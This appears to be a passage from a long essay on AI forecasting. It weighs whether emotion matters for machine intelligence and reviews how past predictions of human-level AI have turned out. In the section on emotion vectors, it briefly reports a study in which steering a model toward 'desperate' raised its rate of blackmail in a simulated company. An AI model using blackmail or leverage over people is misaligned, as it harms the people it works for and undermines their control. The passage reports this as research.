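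The mathematician Athanassios Fokas defends this view at greater length in *Can artificial intelligence reach human thought?* (2023). He objects to defining intelligence as "the ability to accomplish complex goals", which he thinks suits machines but misses most of human thought. People feel something as they pursue a goal, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue, as Garry Kasparov remarked after losing to it, at least did not enjoy beating him. Fokas traces emotional intelligence to the drives to survive and reproduce, and stresses how much the body affects the brain. He adds that an unconscious process precedes every conscious experience, while AI imitates only the conscious work of parts of the cortex. On this view, a machine could pass every test of performance and still not think as people do.

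Fokas's point about the unconscious fits older, rule-following programs better than neural networks, which compute mostly in steps that nobody has put into words. He says deep learning succeeds because it is closer to how brains learn. He also says his analysis is based on current AI and would need extensive changes if someone built a chip combining silicon and neurons.

If emotion only accompanies thinking, a machine could match human performance without it. Emotion would matter to a forecast of performance if people needed it to reason well, and evidence from some patients with brain damage suggests that they do.

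### Patients who could reason but not decide

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described the best-known case in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*. Surgeons had removed a brain tumor from a man he called Elliot, along with damaged tissue from the frontal lobes. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence, memory and language. But he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort a stack of documents. He lost his job and went bankrupt after a bad business venture. He also noticed that subjects no longer upset him the way they once had.

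Damasio's team gave Elliot problems about social situations. He could list ways to handle each one and predict the consequences as well as healthy people could. Afterward, he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

Another patient with similar damage spent almost half an hour choosing between two dates for his next appointment, weighing his other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio suggested the second date, the man agreed at once. But he had just driven safely to the laboratory on icy roads, because he didn't panic and brake when a car ahead skidded.

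Damasio's explanation was the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the brain links the situation to the bodily state that came with it, such as a racing heart or a tight stomach. When the person later considers a similar choice, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex brings back part of that state, and the unpleasant feeling counts against the option before the person has worked through its consequences. These patients had lost this area, which lies low in the frontal lobes. Damasio also allowed for an "as-if body loop", in which the brain represents the bodily change without the body undergoing it.

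### The Iowa gambling task

In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues published a card game to measure the problem. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and picks 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks, without being told how the decks differ.

| Deck | Gain on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totaling $1,250 | Loses $250 |
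| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | Loses $250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totaling $250 | Gains $250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | Gains $250 |

On average, a card from A or B therefore loses $25, and a card from C or D gains $25. But A and B look better at first because they pay twice as much. Healthy players tried all the decks and gradually moved to C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B.

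In a 1997 version, the researchers measured tiny changes in sweating and regularly stopped the game to ask players what they had understood. The ten healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat slightly when about to choose from one, before they could explain what was wrong with those decks. The six patients never developed this sweating response. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose from them.

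Later experiments weakened the case. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that people who chose well nearly always knew which decks were better. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks' penalties came early, and patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. In the original order, the bad decks paid well at first, so the patients may have had trouble unlearning an early preference for them. Many healthy people also keep choosing deck B, which rarely imposes a penalty. People with spinal injuries in the neck, whose brains receive much less feedback from the body, play about as well as anyone else. Damasio's supporters can reply that other nerves and hormones still carry signals, or that the as-if loop makes up for the missing ones.

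The game is therefore weak evidence that good decisions depend on signals from the body. The patients' lives are better evidence that someone can reason well on tests and still decide badly. But the same injury dulled their emotions and harmed their judgment, so one loss may not have caused the other. Neurons in a neighboring area of monkeys' brains track how much an animal values the drinks on offer. Perhaps the patients had lost the ability to compare values, and their dulled emotions were a separate result of the injury. Either way, people seem to need a quick sense of how good an option is.

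### What emotion researchers disagree about

Researchers who agree that emotions guide behavior still disagree about what an emotion is. Jaak Panksepp located basic emotions in old circuits deep in the brain that people share with other mammals. Electrically stimulating particular places in these circuits can make an animal attack or flee. Panksepp identified seven of these emotional systems, including fear, rage and care, and believed that animals feel emotions when the systems are active.

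Joseph LeDoux, who studied how the amygdala makes rats freeze at a sound they have learned to associate with a shock, thinks this view treats two separate things as one. Survival circuits detect danger and prepare the body, and can do so without any feeling. Conscious fear arises when other parts of the brain, mainly in the cortex, interpret what is going on. A threatening picture can activate the amygdala even when it appears too briefly for the viewer to notice it or report fear. People without a working amygdala can still feel afraid. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked three such patients to inhale carbon dioxide, and all three panicked.

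Lisa Feldman Barrett doubts that the brain has a ready-made circuit for each emotion. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain uses concepts learned from experience to interpret signals from the body. A pounding heart can be part of fear on a cliff or excitement at a concert. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, cite evidence for her view, including a large review of brain-imaging studies that found no region that responded consistently and specifically to a single emotion. However, imaging blurs together the activity of many thousands of neurons, and computer programs can distinguish some emotions using patterns of activity across the whole brain.

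"Emotion is not understood" can therefore mean that nobody has settled which circuits produce it, how much of it people learn, or why it feels like anything. Whether this delays machines depends on whether they need to recognize people's emotions, to have something that guides their decisions as emotion guides people's, or to feel emotions. One of these abilities can exist without another, as when Elliot could tell that a picture was disturbing without feeling disturbed.

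### Recognizing emotions

Researchers who see no reason to give machines feelings may still want machines to recognize feelings in people. In a discussion in *Inspired, but not mimicking*, the computer scientist Zhou argues that AI should provide useful tools, which do not need consciousness or emotions of their own. Another participant, Fu, replies that machines that cooperate with people as counterparts would have to recognize human emotions and respond appropriately.

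Language models already do better than most people on written tests of emotional intelligence. In December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3 (*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, 2025). The models averaged 81%, while people had averaged 56% in earlier studies. Random guessing would score about 27%.

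One question asks whether Alfonso, whose unpleasant supervisor has left the company, is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer is relief. Another describes a boss who complains about neglected work just after the reader has finished an important project, and offers four thoughts, two helpful and two harmful. A model earns full marks by picking the helpful thoughts, whether or not it feels any irritation that it needs to control.

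The comparison with people has several weaknesses. The human scores came from earlier samples, mostly of university students. The correct answers came from experts or psychological theories, so a high score partly measures agreement with those sources. The questions are available online, so the models may have been trained on them. Schlegel and colleagues left out a subtest on recognizing emotions from nonverbal cues, though they cite research indicating that automatic systems recognize emotions from video and audio about as well as people do.

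Memorized answers can't easily explain the second part of their study, in which they asked ChatGPT-4 to write new questions. They gave the original and new questions to 467 people, who found them equally difficult on average. People who did well on the original questions also tended to do well on the new ones, with a correlation of 0.46. The skill has also become more dependable. GPT-3.5, an older model, had scores on one of the same tests that depended on whether the prompt first asked it to appraise the situation, according to *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents*.

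Models can also write replies that seem caring. Schlegel and colleagues mention a study in which raters judged ChatGPT's answers to medical questions in an online forum better and more empathetic than physicians'. Puri expected that machines would not achieve empathy for a long time, but within about six years of that forecast they could produce a convincing version of it in writing.

Elliot's case is a reason not to infer too much from this, because he too did well on hypothetical questions about social situations but ruined his own social life. Showing that a machine can handle people well over months would require watching it deal with actual colleagues or customers.

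### Emotion as a value function

Reinforcement learning already has a term for a running estimate of how well things are going. A value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from a situation *s* onward:

V(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … | s].

Each *r* is a later reward, and *E* is the average over everything that might happen next.

Suppose an agent chooses plan A or plan B, then carries it out and earns 1 point if it succeeds. Plan A works 60% of the time and plan B 20%, so V(A) is 0.6 and V(B) is 0.2. If the agent chooses by tossing a coin, its expected reward at the start is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.4. Choosing B lowers this to 0.2, and the agent can learn from the drop immediately. Without a value function, it would have to carry out the plan before it learned anything. Plan B would still succeed one time in five, and that success would push the agent toward the worse plan.

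A player who feels uneasy while reaching for deck B gets a similar early warning. There is also good evidence that brains use such signals. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire faster when a reward is better than expected and slow down when an expected reward does not arrive, much like the changes in value in the example.

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever suggested that human emotions do this job. Sutskever co-authored AlexNet, the network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, co-founded OpenAI, and later founded Safe Superintelligence (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever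 did not name him, but the story closely resembles Elliot's. When Patel asked what corresponds to emotion in machine learning, Sutskever answered, "It should be some kind of a value function thing."

Sutskever thinks evolution may have built emotions into the way people judge how they are doing. A teenager learning to drive can tell at once that she is driving badly, without a teacher scoring each turn. He thinks emotions work in so many situations because they are simple, though they can also mislead people, as hunger does where food is plentiful, if it counts as an emotion.

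The brain-damaged man's case isn't clear evidence that machines need an equivalent of emotion. *On Dwarkesh Patel's second interview with Ilya Sutskever* treats him as an example of how robust evolution's designs can be, since he remained fine in many ways. Sutskever said that a machine might acquire whatever the man had lost from ordinary training on text, though he did not think this was obvious.

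Engineers have built value functions for years without a theory of emotion. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one to estimate its chance of winning from each position. Building one for open-ended work is harder. Patel cited a concern from the Chinese company DeepSeek that a long attempt at a problem can take too many paths for a model to learn the value of each intermediate step. A programmer may also start with a wrong idea, go back and still succeed. Sutskever dismissed the concern as a lack of faith in deep learning and expected value functions to become useful.

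But he told Patel that value functions only make learning more efficient, and that machines could get the same results without them if given more time. He thought a more fundamental problem was that models generalize far worse than people. He forecast that a system that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away, or roughly 2030 to 2045. That range covers the whole problem of learning, so it isn't an estimate of how long it would take to give machines emotions.

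### Emotion-like activity in language models

Language models may have learned some of the functions of emotion from human writing. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then averaged the network's internal activity as it processed each emotion's stories. From each of these averages they subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a distinctive pattern for each emotion that they call an emotion vector.

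The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user writes that Tylenol has taken away all their pain, the "terrified" vector is more active if the dose is 8,000 milligrams than if it is 1,000. The vectors also affect what the model does. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and rated each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had picked an activity half the time, it would pick it 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% of the time with "hostile" added.

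This resembles Sutskever's proposal, because a simple signal makes an option more or less attractive. But the researchers did not show that the vectors estimate future reward or help the model learn, as a value function does. The signals sometimes made behavior worse. Goldenberg and Gross report that strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%. In transcripts from training, "unsettled" and "hysterical" were active when the model repeatedly announced a final answer and then rechecked its work. Damasio's patient got stuck choosing between two dates because he seemed to feel too little, but the model got stuck while these vectors were active, so emotion-like activity alone evidently doesn't prevent indecision.

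Goldenberg and Gross, who study human emotion, think the Anthropic team has found concepts of emotions rather than working emotions. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes motivation, and these effects last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's vectors merely influence its output, as any other part of the context does. They also argue that each emotion has a consistent pattern in Claude, whereas the patterns in human brains vary.

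They reasonably demand evidence that processing changes. Their point about variable patterns matters less for performance, since a machine could do the same work with more uniform signals. They also say Claude's attention does not narrow, but the experiments they discuss mostly measured choices and text. A language model gives different weights to different parts of its input, so researchers could test whether adding a fear vector concentrates those weights on a threat.

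Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state and found no convincing sign of one. The vectors track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the model's own character and people in stories. A person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading something cheerful. The model may instead draw on the earlier text each time the news becomes relevant, which could have a similar effect on its behavior.

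Other research suggests that emotion in these models has several parts. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) distinguishes how models register that a text is emotional from how they categorize the emotion. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) links emotional signals to models' internal states and to the behavior of agents. Neither study needed an agreed theory of human emotion. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab, calls it debatable whether such work can teach us about emotion in brains.

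For a forecast, it matters more that these vectors appeared without anyone designing them. Developers trained the model to predict human text, and to predict it well, the model had to represent how frustrated customers and desperate characters behave. Developers produced such a model without settling whether LeDoux or Barrett is right.

### Whether a machine could feel

Damasio has also argued that feeling depends on having a body to maintain. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Damasio start from the fact that a living body must keep its temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within narrow limits or die, a process biologists call homeostasis. They think feelings are an organism's experience of how well this regulation is going, and that this is why events matter to the organism. Losing a game doesn't matter to a chess program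 in this way, because the program has no body to keep alive.

They leave open the possibility that machines could feel, and propose robots made of soft materials, with sensors throughout their bodies, that can be damaged and must keep themselves working. Such a robot would have its own reason to prefer one outcome to another, and they hope this would also make it behave more flexibly.

The philosopher Dorothea Olkowski, who is more pessimistic, argues in *The brain is not a computer* that consciousness begins in the brainstem, and that the brain's signals are too chemical, too slow and too dependent on the body to reduce to the yes-or-no logic of computers. The objection about binary logic is weak, because computers routinely use binary numbers to model slow, continuous chemistry. The objection about the body is harder to dismiss, because a model of feeling might feel nothing, just as a model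 of digestion doesn't digest food.

Functionalists reply that a state is a feeling because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Pain, for example, is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature protect itself and avoid the cause in future. The philosopher David Chalmers supports a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with chips that responded in exactly the same way. Her behavior would stay the same, so if her feelings faded, she would still sincerely insist that they hadn't, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. His opponents can answer that no chip could reproduce everything a neuron does, including its response to hormones.

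Goldenberg and Gross take a functional view of emotion that requires neither a biological body nor conscious feeling. They point out that a crowd, which has no single body, can show something like collective fear, in which its attention narrows and its decisions speed up. Because their view doesn't require conscious feeling, it leaves open whether the crowd, or a machine that met their test, would feel anything.

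Man and Damasio could accept much of functionalism and still say that staying alive is part of the role that defines a feeling. Someone who agrees will think a robot that maintains its own body is a better candidate for feeling than a language model in a data center. Damasio's as-if loop, in which a brain sometimes represents a bodily change that isn't taking place, makes this position harder to hold. If that representation can produce a feeling for a moment, he needs to explain why it couldn't do so for longer. Sutskever told Patel that AI will be sentient, but he did not explain how anyone would find out.

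### Emotion in a forecast

Lack of feeling could delay machines that experience life as people do, which was part of Brooks's target in 2017. It is a much weaker reason to push back forecasts of performance. Mogi (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, human cognition, and conscious supremacy*, notes that AI systems already seem to show intelligence without consciousness. Some patients may want a nurse who really cares about them, which a machine without feelings could never offer. But the definition of high-level machine intelligence excludes such tasks, so they need not delay it.

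Recognizing emotions is part of many jobs, from nursing to sales, so a machine that couldn't do it would fall short of human performance. Given the test results, this requirement is a poor reason to expect a long wait before machines can do written work. Face-to-face work is less certain, because a machine would have to follow expressions and tone of voice in real time and keep responding well for months.

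The strongest case for a later date is about judgment. Experienced researchers often drop a bad idea after a day, while an agent that can't tell how its work is going may pursue it for weeks. METR's weak results on designing evaluations suggest agents still have this sort of problem, even though they can finish long programming tasks. Faster computers could compensate if the problem is only that the agent learns more slowly, as Sutskever expects, but they would help less where each attempt takes months in the real world.

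Much of this overlaps with learning on the job, since employees improve partly by noticing what went well. A forecaster who has already moved her date later because machines don't learn from experience should therefore adjust it little, if at all, for emotion. If agents begin to abandon unpromising research early and for good reasons, she should move the date closer again, even if psychologists still disagree about what fear is.

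## How past forecasts have turned out

People have been setting dates for thinking machines since 1950, and many of those dates have passed. The best-known early forecasts gave dates that were too soon. Several of them are misquoted, which can make them look better or worse than they were.

### The early dates

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, the original Turing test. He expected that "in about fifty years' time" computers with a memory of about 10^9 binary digits would play so well that "an average interrogator will not have more than 70 per cent chance" of telling the machine from the person after five minutes. The machine had to fool people only three times in ten. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, correctly describe this as a 30% pass rate, but on the next page they restate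 it as a prediction that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2000.

Turing was right about the hardware, since an ordinary home computer had about that much memory in 2000. The software took about 25 years longer. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute tests, after the researchers told the model to play a particular character.

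Other pioneers were bolder. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop thought that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes this forecast among its five case studies. In a 1957 lecture quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Nobody can score that second claim, because it sets no deadline. In the published lecture, they also predicted that a computer would "be the world's chess champion" within ten years, according to University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*. It took 40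 years, until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

In the 1960s Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". His standard is close to the later definition of HLMI, though he didn't require machines to be cheaper than people. The forecast was wrong whether its deadline was 1985 or 1980. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* traces the sentence to a 1965 book, while *This week in The History of AI* credits another of his books, from 1960.

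Two famous forecasts are attributed to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* quotes the first, from 1967, as "Within a generation the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will substantially be solved." In the same sentence, Minsky said that few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, so he allowed for some exceptions. The journalist Brad Darrach reported the second, more extreme forecast in Life in 1970, quoting Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky later insisted that Darrach had misquoted him, so the 1967 sentence is a fairer test of his judgment.

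These men weren't typical of their field. When Donald Michie polled computer scientists in 1972, their median forecast was that human-level AI was about 50 years away. The boldest forecasts are a poor sample because people repeat them for having failed so badly. Muehlhauser (2016) asked whether past excitement about AI should lead us to adjust today's forecasts. Answering that requires a collection of forecasts that weren't chosen for being wrong.

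### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had found by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for roughly human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave even odds, or the median if a source reported several experts' dates. If a forecaster dated only a slightly weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

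About a third of the predicted dates (34 of 95) fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. The share was 34% among the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 39% among the other 33. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that current forecasts resembled the 15 that had already failed.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, a popular suspicion that forecasters expect a technology to arrive just in time to save them from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT noticed that colleagues who predicted copying minds into computers tended to expect it around the time they turned 70. Of the 55 predictions of human-level AI for which the pair could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave dates within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This counts against the claim that people choose dates at the very end of their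 lives, but it doesn't rule out a weaker tendency to choose dates they will live to see.

The finding about experts rests on a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala accept that they misread a column in their spreadsheet, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Brooks, Kurzweil and three others appeared as both experts and non-experts. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, counted as an expert.

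AI Impacts reclassified the forecasters by occupation, and Armstrong recalculated how far ahead each group's predicted dates were. AI Impacts (2015) gives the medians for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates over 75 years ahead | Median year, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
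| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

So predicted dates do differ with expertise, though the samples are tiny (the last two groups had six recent predictions each). The 18-year gap between the two kinds of AI researcher may come from differences in knowledge, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. AI Impacts also found that survey respondents give dates about a decade later than similar people do in public statements, probably because people with surprising dates are keener to announce them.

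Like the original study, the re-analysis found little sign that people set dates to suit their own lifespans. If they did, older forecasters should predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was only −0.017.

Some of the remaining pattern comes from the method. Armstrong's midpoint rule puts "in about 100 years" 50 years later than "within about 100 years", though the speakers may have meant the same thing. We can learn little from the 15 failures about which forecasts to distrust. Human-level machines had not arrived by 2012, so every forecast whose date had passed had failed, however careful it was.

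Armstrong and Sotala's best argument for doubting experts rests on research in psychology, not on the spreadsheet. Psychologists find that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Experts can get that kind of feedback when they forecast smaller advances, but those who predict human-level AI won't get it for decades.

### The Brier score and the Mathematical Olympiad

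Researchers often grade probabilities with the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an automated forecasting system, defines it for one question as

(p − o)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for a set of questions is the average. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

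A forecaster gets the lowest (best) expected score by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she believes an event has a 30% chance. If she says 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. Saying 50% would raise it to 0.25, and saying 0% would raise it to 0.30.

In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI specialists 8.6%. The superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the AI specialists' is 0.84. The table adds the tournament's three other AI benchmarks, treating each result as a yes-or-no event.

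| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score | Experts' probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY (questions on long passages) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

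Both groups would have scored much better by answering 50% every time. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. The four results weren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four, so the table shows one large error about the pace of AI. The superforecasters' error was more severe. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, compared with 1 in 500 for the experts'.

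Forecasters made the same error in an earlier experiment. From 2021 to 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. In the first year his forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to reach about 13%, but it reached 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself gave the best-calibrated probabilities, while superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most. By the second year machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

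### What the tournament found outside AI

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the total was 10,000. Experts forecast more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI scores may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology in their own field.

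Across the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which these rules predict well, but assuming no change would have been useless for the Olympiad.

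Other records show that forecasts about AI can be informative. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a Metaculus tournament that ran from December 2018 to December 2019. The crowd's average Brier score was 0.146 on the questions that had resolved by the time of the report. Someone who gave the correct answer a 62% probability every time would get about the same score, which is useful but far from certain. Many of the tournament's 100 questions were still open, and those that resolved first may have been the easiest.

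### The researchers' milestones

The surveys of AI researchers also produced dates that people can now check. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and published the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022. In June 2023, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table gives some of the years by which the median respondent saw a 50% chance of AI reaching a milestone.

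| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Achieved, as of June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | No |
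| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | No |
| Match the top students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | No |

Alexander counted six milestones that arrived before the dates forecast in the 2016 survey and six that were late, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". Only Angry Birds fell outside the respondents' 90% range. The 2022 forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones arrived before their median dates and none arrived late, and the respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Some, including the poker result, had already happened when the survey went out. ChatGPT achieved five more about three months later, although the respondents had expected those to take four to ten years.

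Alexander suspects that the 2016 group was lucky. People may say "five to ten years" whenever they are asked about a problem of medium difficulty, because that distance sounds right. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later, which is halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same distance. The order in which researchers in 2022 expected machines to achieve the tasks also correlated only weakly (0.1 to 0.2) with the actual order.

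His grading has problems. He counts six late milestones, but the dates in his table show at least seven. He also counts two milestones, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from video, as achieved when he grades the 2016 survey but not when he grades the 2022 one. If neither had happened, the 2016 group would have only four early arrivals. The accurate forecast for history essays depends on how he combined the survey answers. Grace and colleagues combined them differently and got 2026. He also graded before many of the forecast dates had passed. By June 2023, a milestone expected in 2026 could already count as early, but not yet as late.

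A later result makes the 2022 forecast look better. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, where the best student scored 90. If DeepSeek's grading was sound, the date forecast in 2016 was about 26 years too late, while the one forecast in 2022 was only about two years too late. So the researchers had revised their expectations about mathematics a long way in the right direction, even though they did not foresee what language models would soon do.

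### Recent panels and AI 2027

Newer forecasts have also tended to underestimate progress on tests. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in a comment below the article that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved at most one each and three between them. The forecast for 2030 was clearly too low, but a few extra solutions were enough to beat it.

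In the spring of 2026 the same panel predicted the longest task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, all about double the record when the survey opened. By May 8 a model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's forecast and nearly matched the other two.

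Forecasters who expect very fast progress have erred the other way. In the first year of *AI 2027*, measured progress went at about 65% of the pace that Lifland and Kokotajlo had predicted. *AI 2027* had AI agents scoring 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but GPT-5 scored about 75% that August. At 65% of the pace, events that the scenario fits into two years would take a little over three. The superforecasters missed by much more on the Olympiad, but the two errors are hard to compare because a scenario describes one path without giving its probability. The 65% estimate is also Lifland and Kokotajlo's assessment of their own work, and progress sped up again in 2026.

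### Deadlines that passed, and events that came early

Company leaders have missed some of their dates by more. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began offering rides in Austin in June 2025, with a small fleet and an employee in each passenger seat. In March 2024, Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Leading models that year still needed saved notes to recall a new colleague's name the next day.

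Some claims are too vague to settle. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, but he hadn't limited the forecast to them. Independent scientists also predict changes too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that medical schools should stop training them. Hospitals still employ radiologists and need more of them.

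Skeptics have made comparable mistakes. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. AlphaGo did so 19 years later.

Brooks has kept one of the few long public records on the skeptical side. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every January since, including in 2026. He expected the next big thing in AI after deep learning to arrive between 2023 and 2027, which fits the sudden prominence of large language models fairly well. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off anywhere within part of a major US city before 2032, but Waymo opened one to everybody in San Francisco in June 2024. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help when they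 get stuck, so someone with a strict definition of "driverless" could argue that his prediction hasn't failed. On an ordinary reading, though, his date was about eight years too late, while Musk's date for robotaxis was years too early.

### What remains untested

All these scores concern narrow achievements, most of them within ten years of the forecast. Longer-range forecasts are much harder to grade. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead but found little useful evidence in it, partly because many of the forecasts were too vague to judge.

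Many forecasts of human-level machines have failed, all of them by predicting the machines too early. Because the machines have not arrived yet, no forecast could have been proved too late. Someone who said in 1965 that they were 300 years away might be wrong by two centuries, and we would not know it yet. A list of failed forecasts therefore makes optimists look worse than skeptics, whichever group is closer to the truth. The list does show that confident and eminent people have been wrong, which is a reason to doubt any narrow range of dates.

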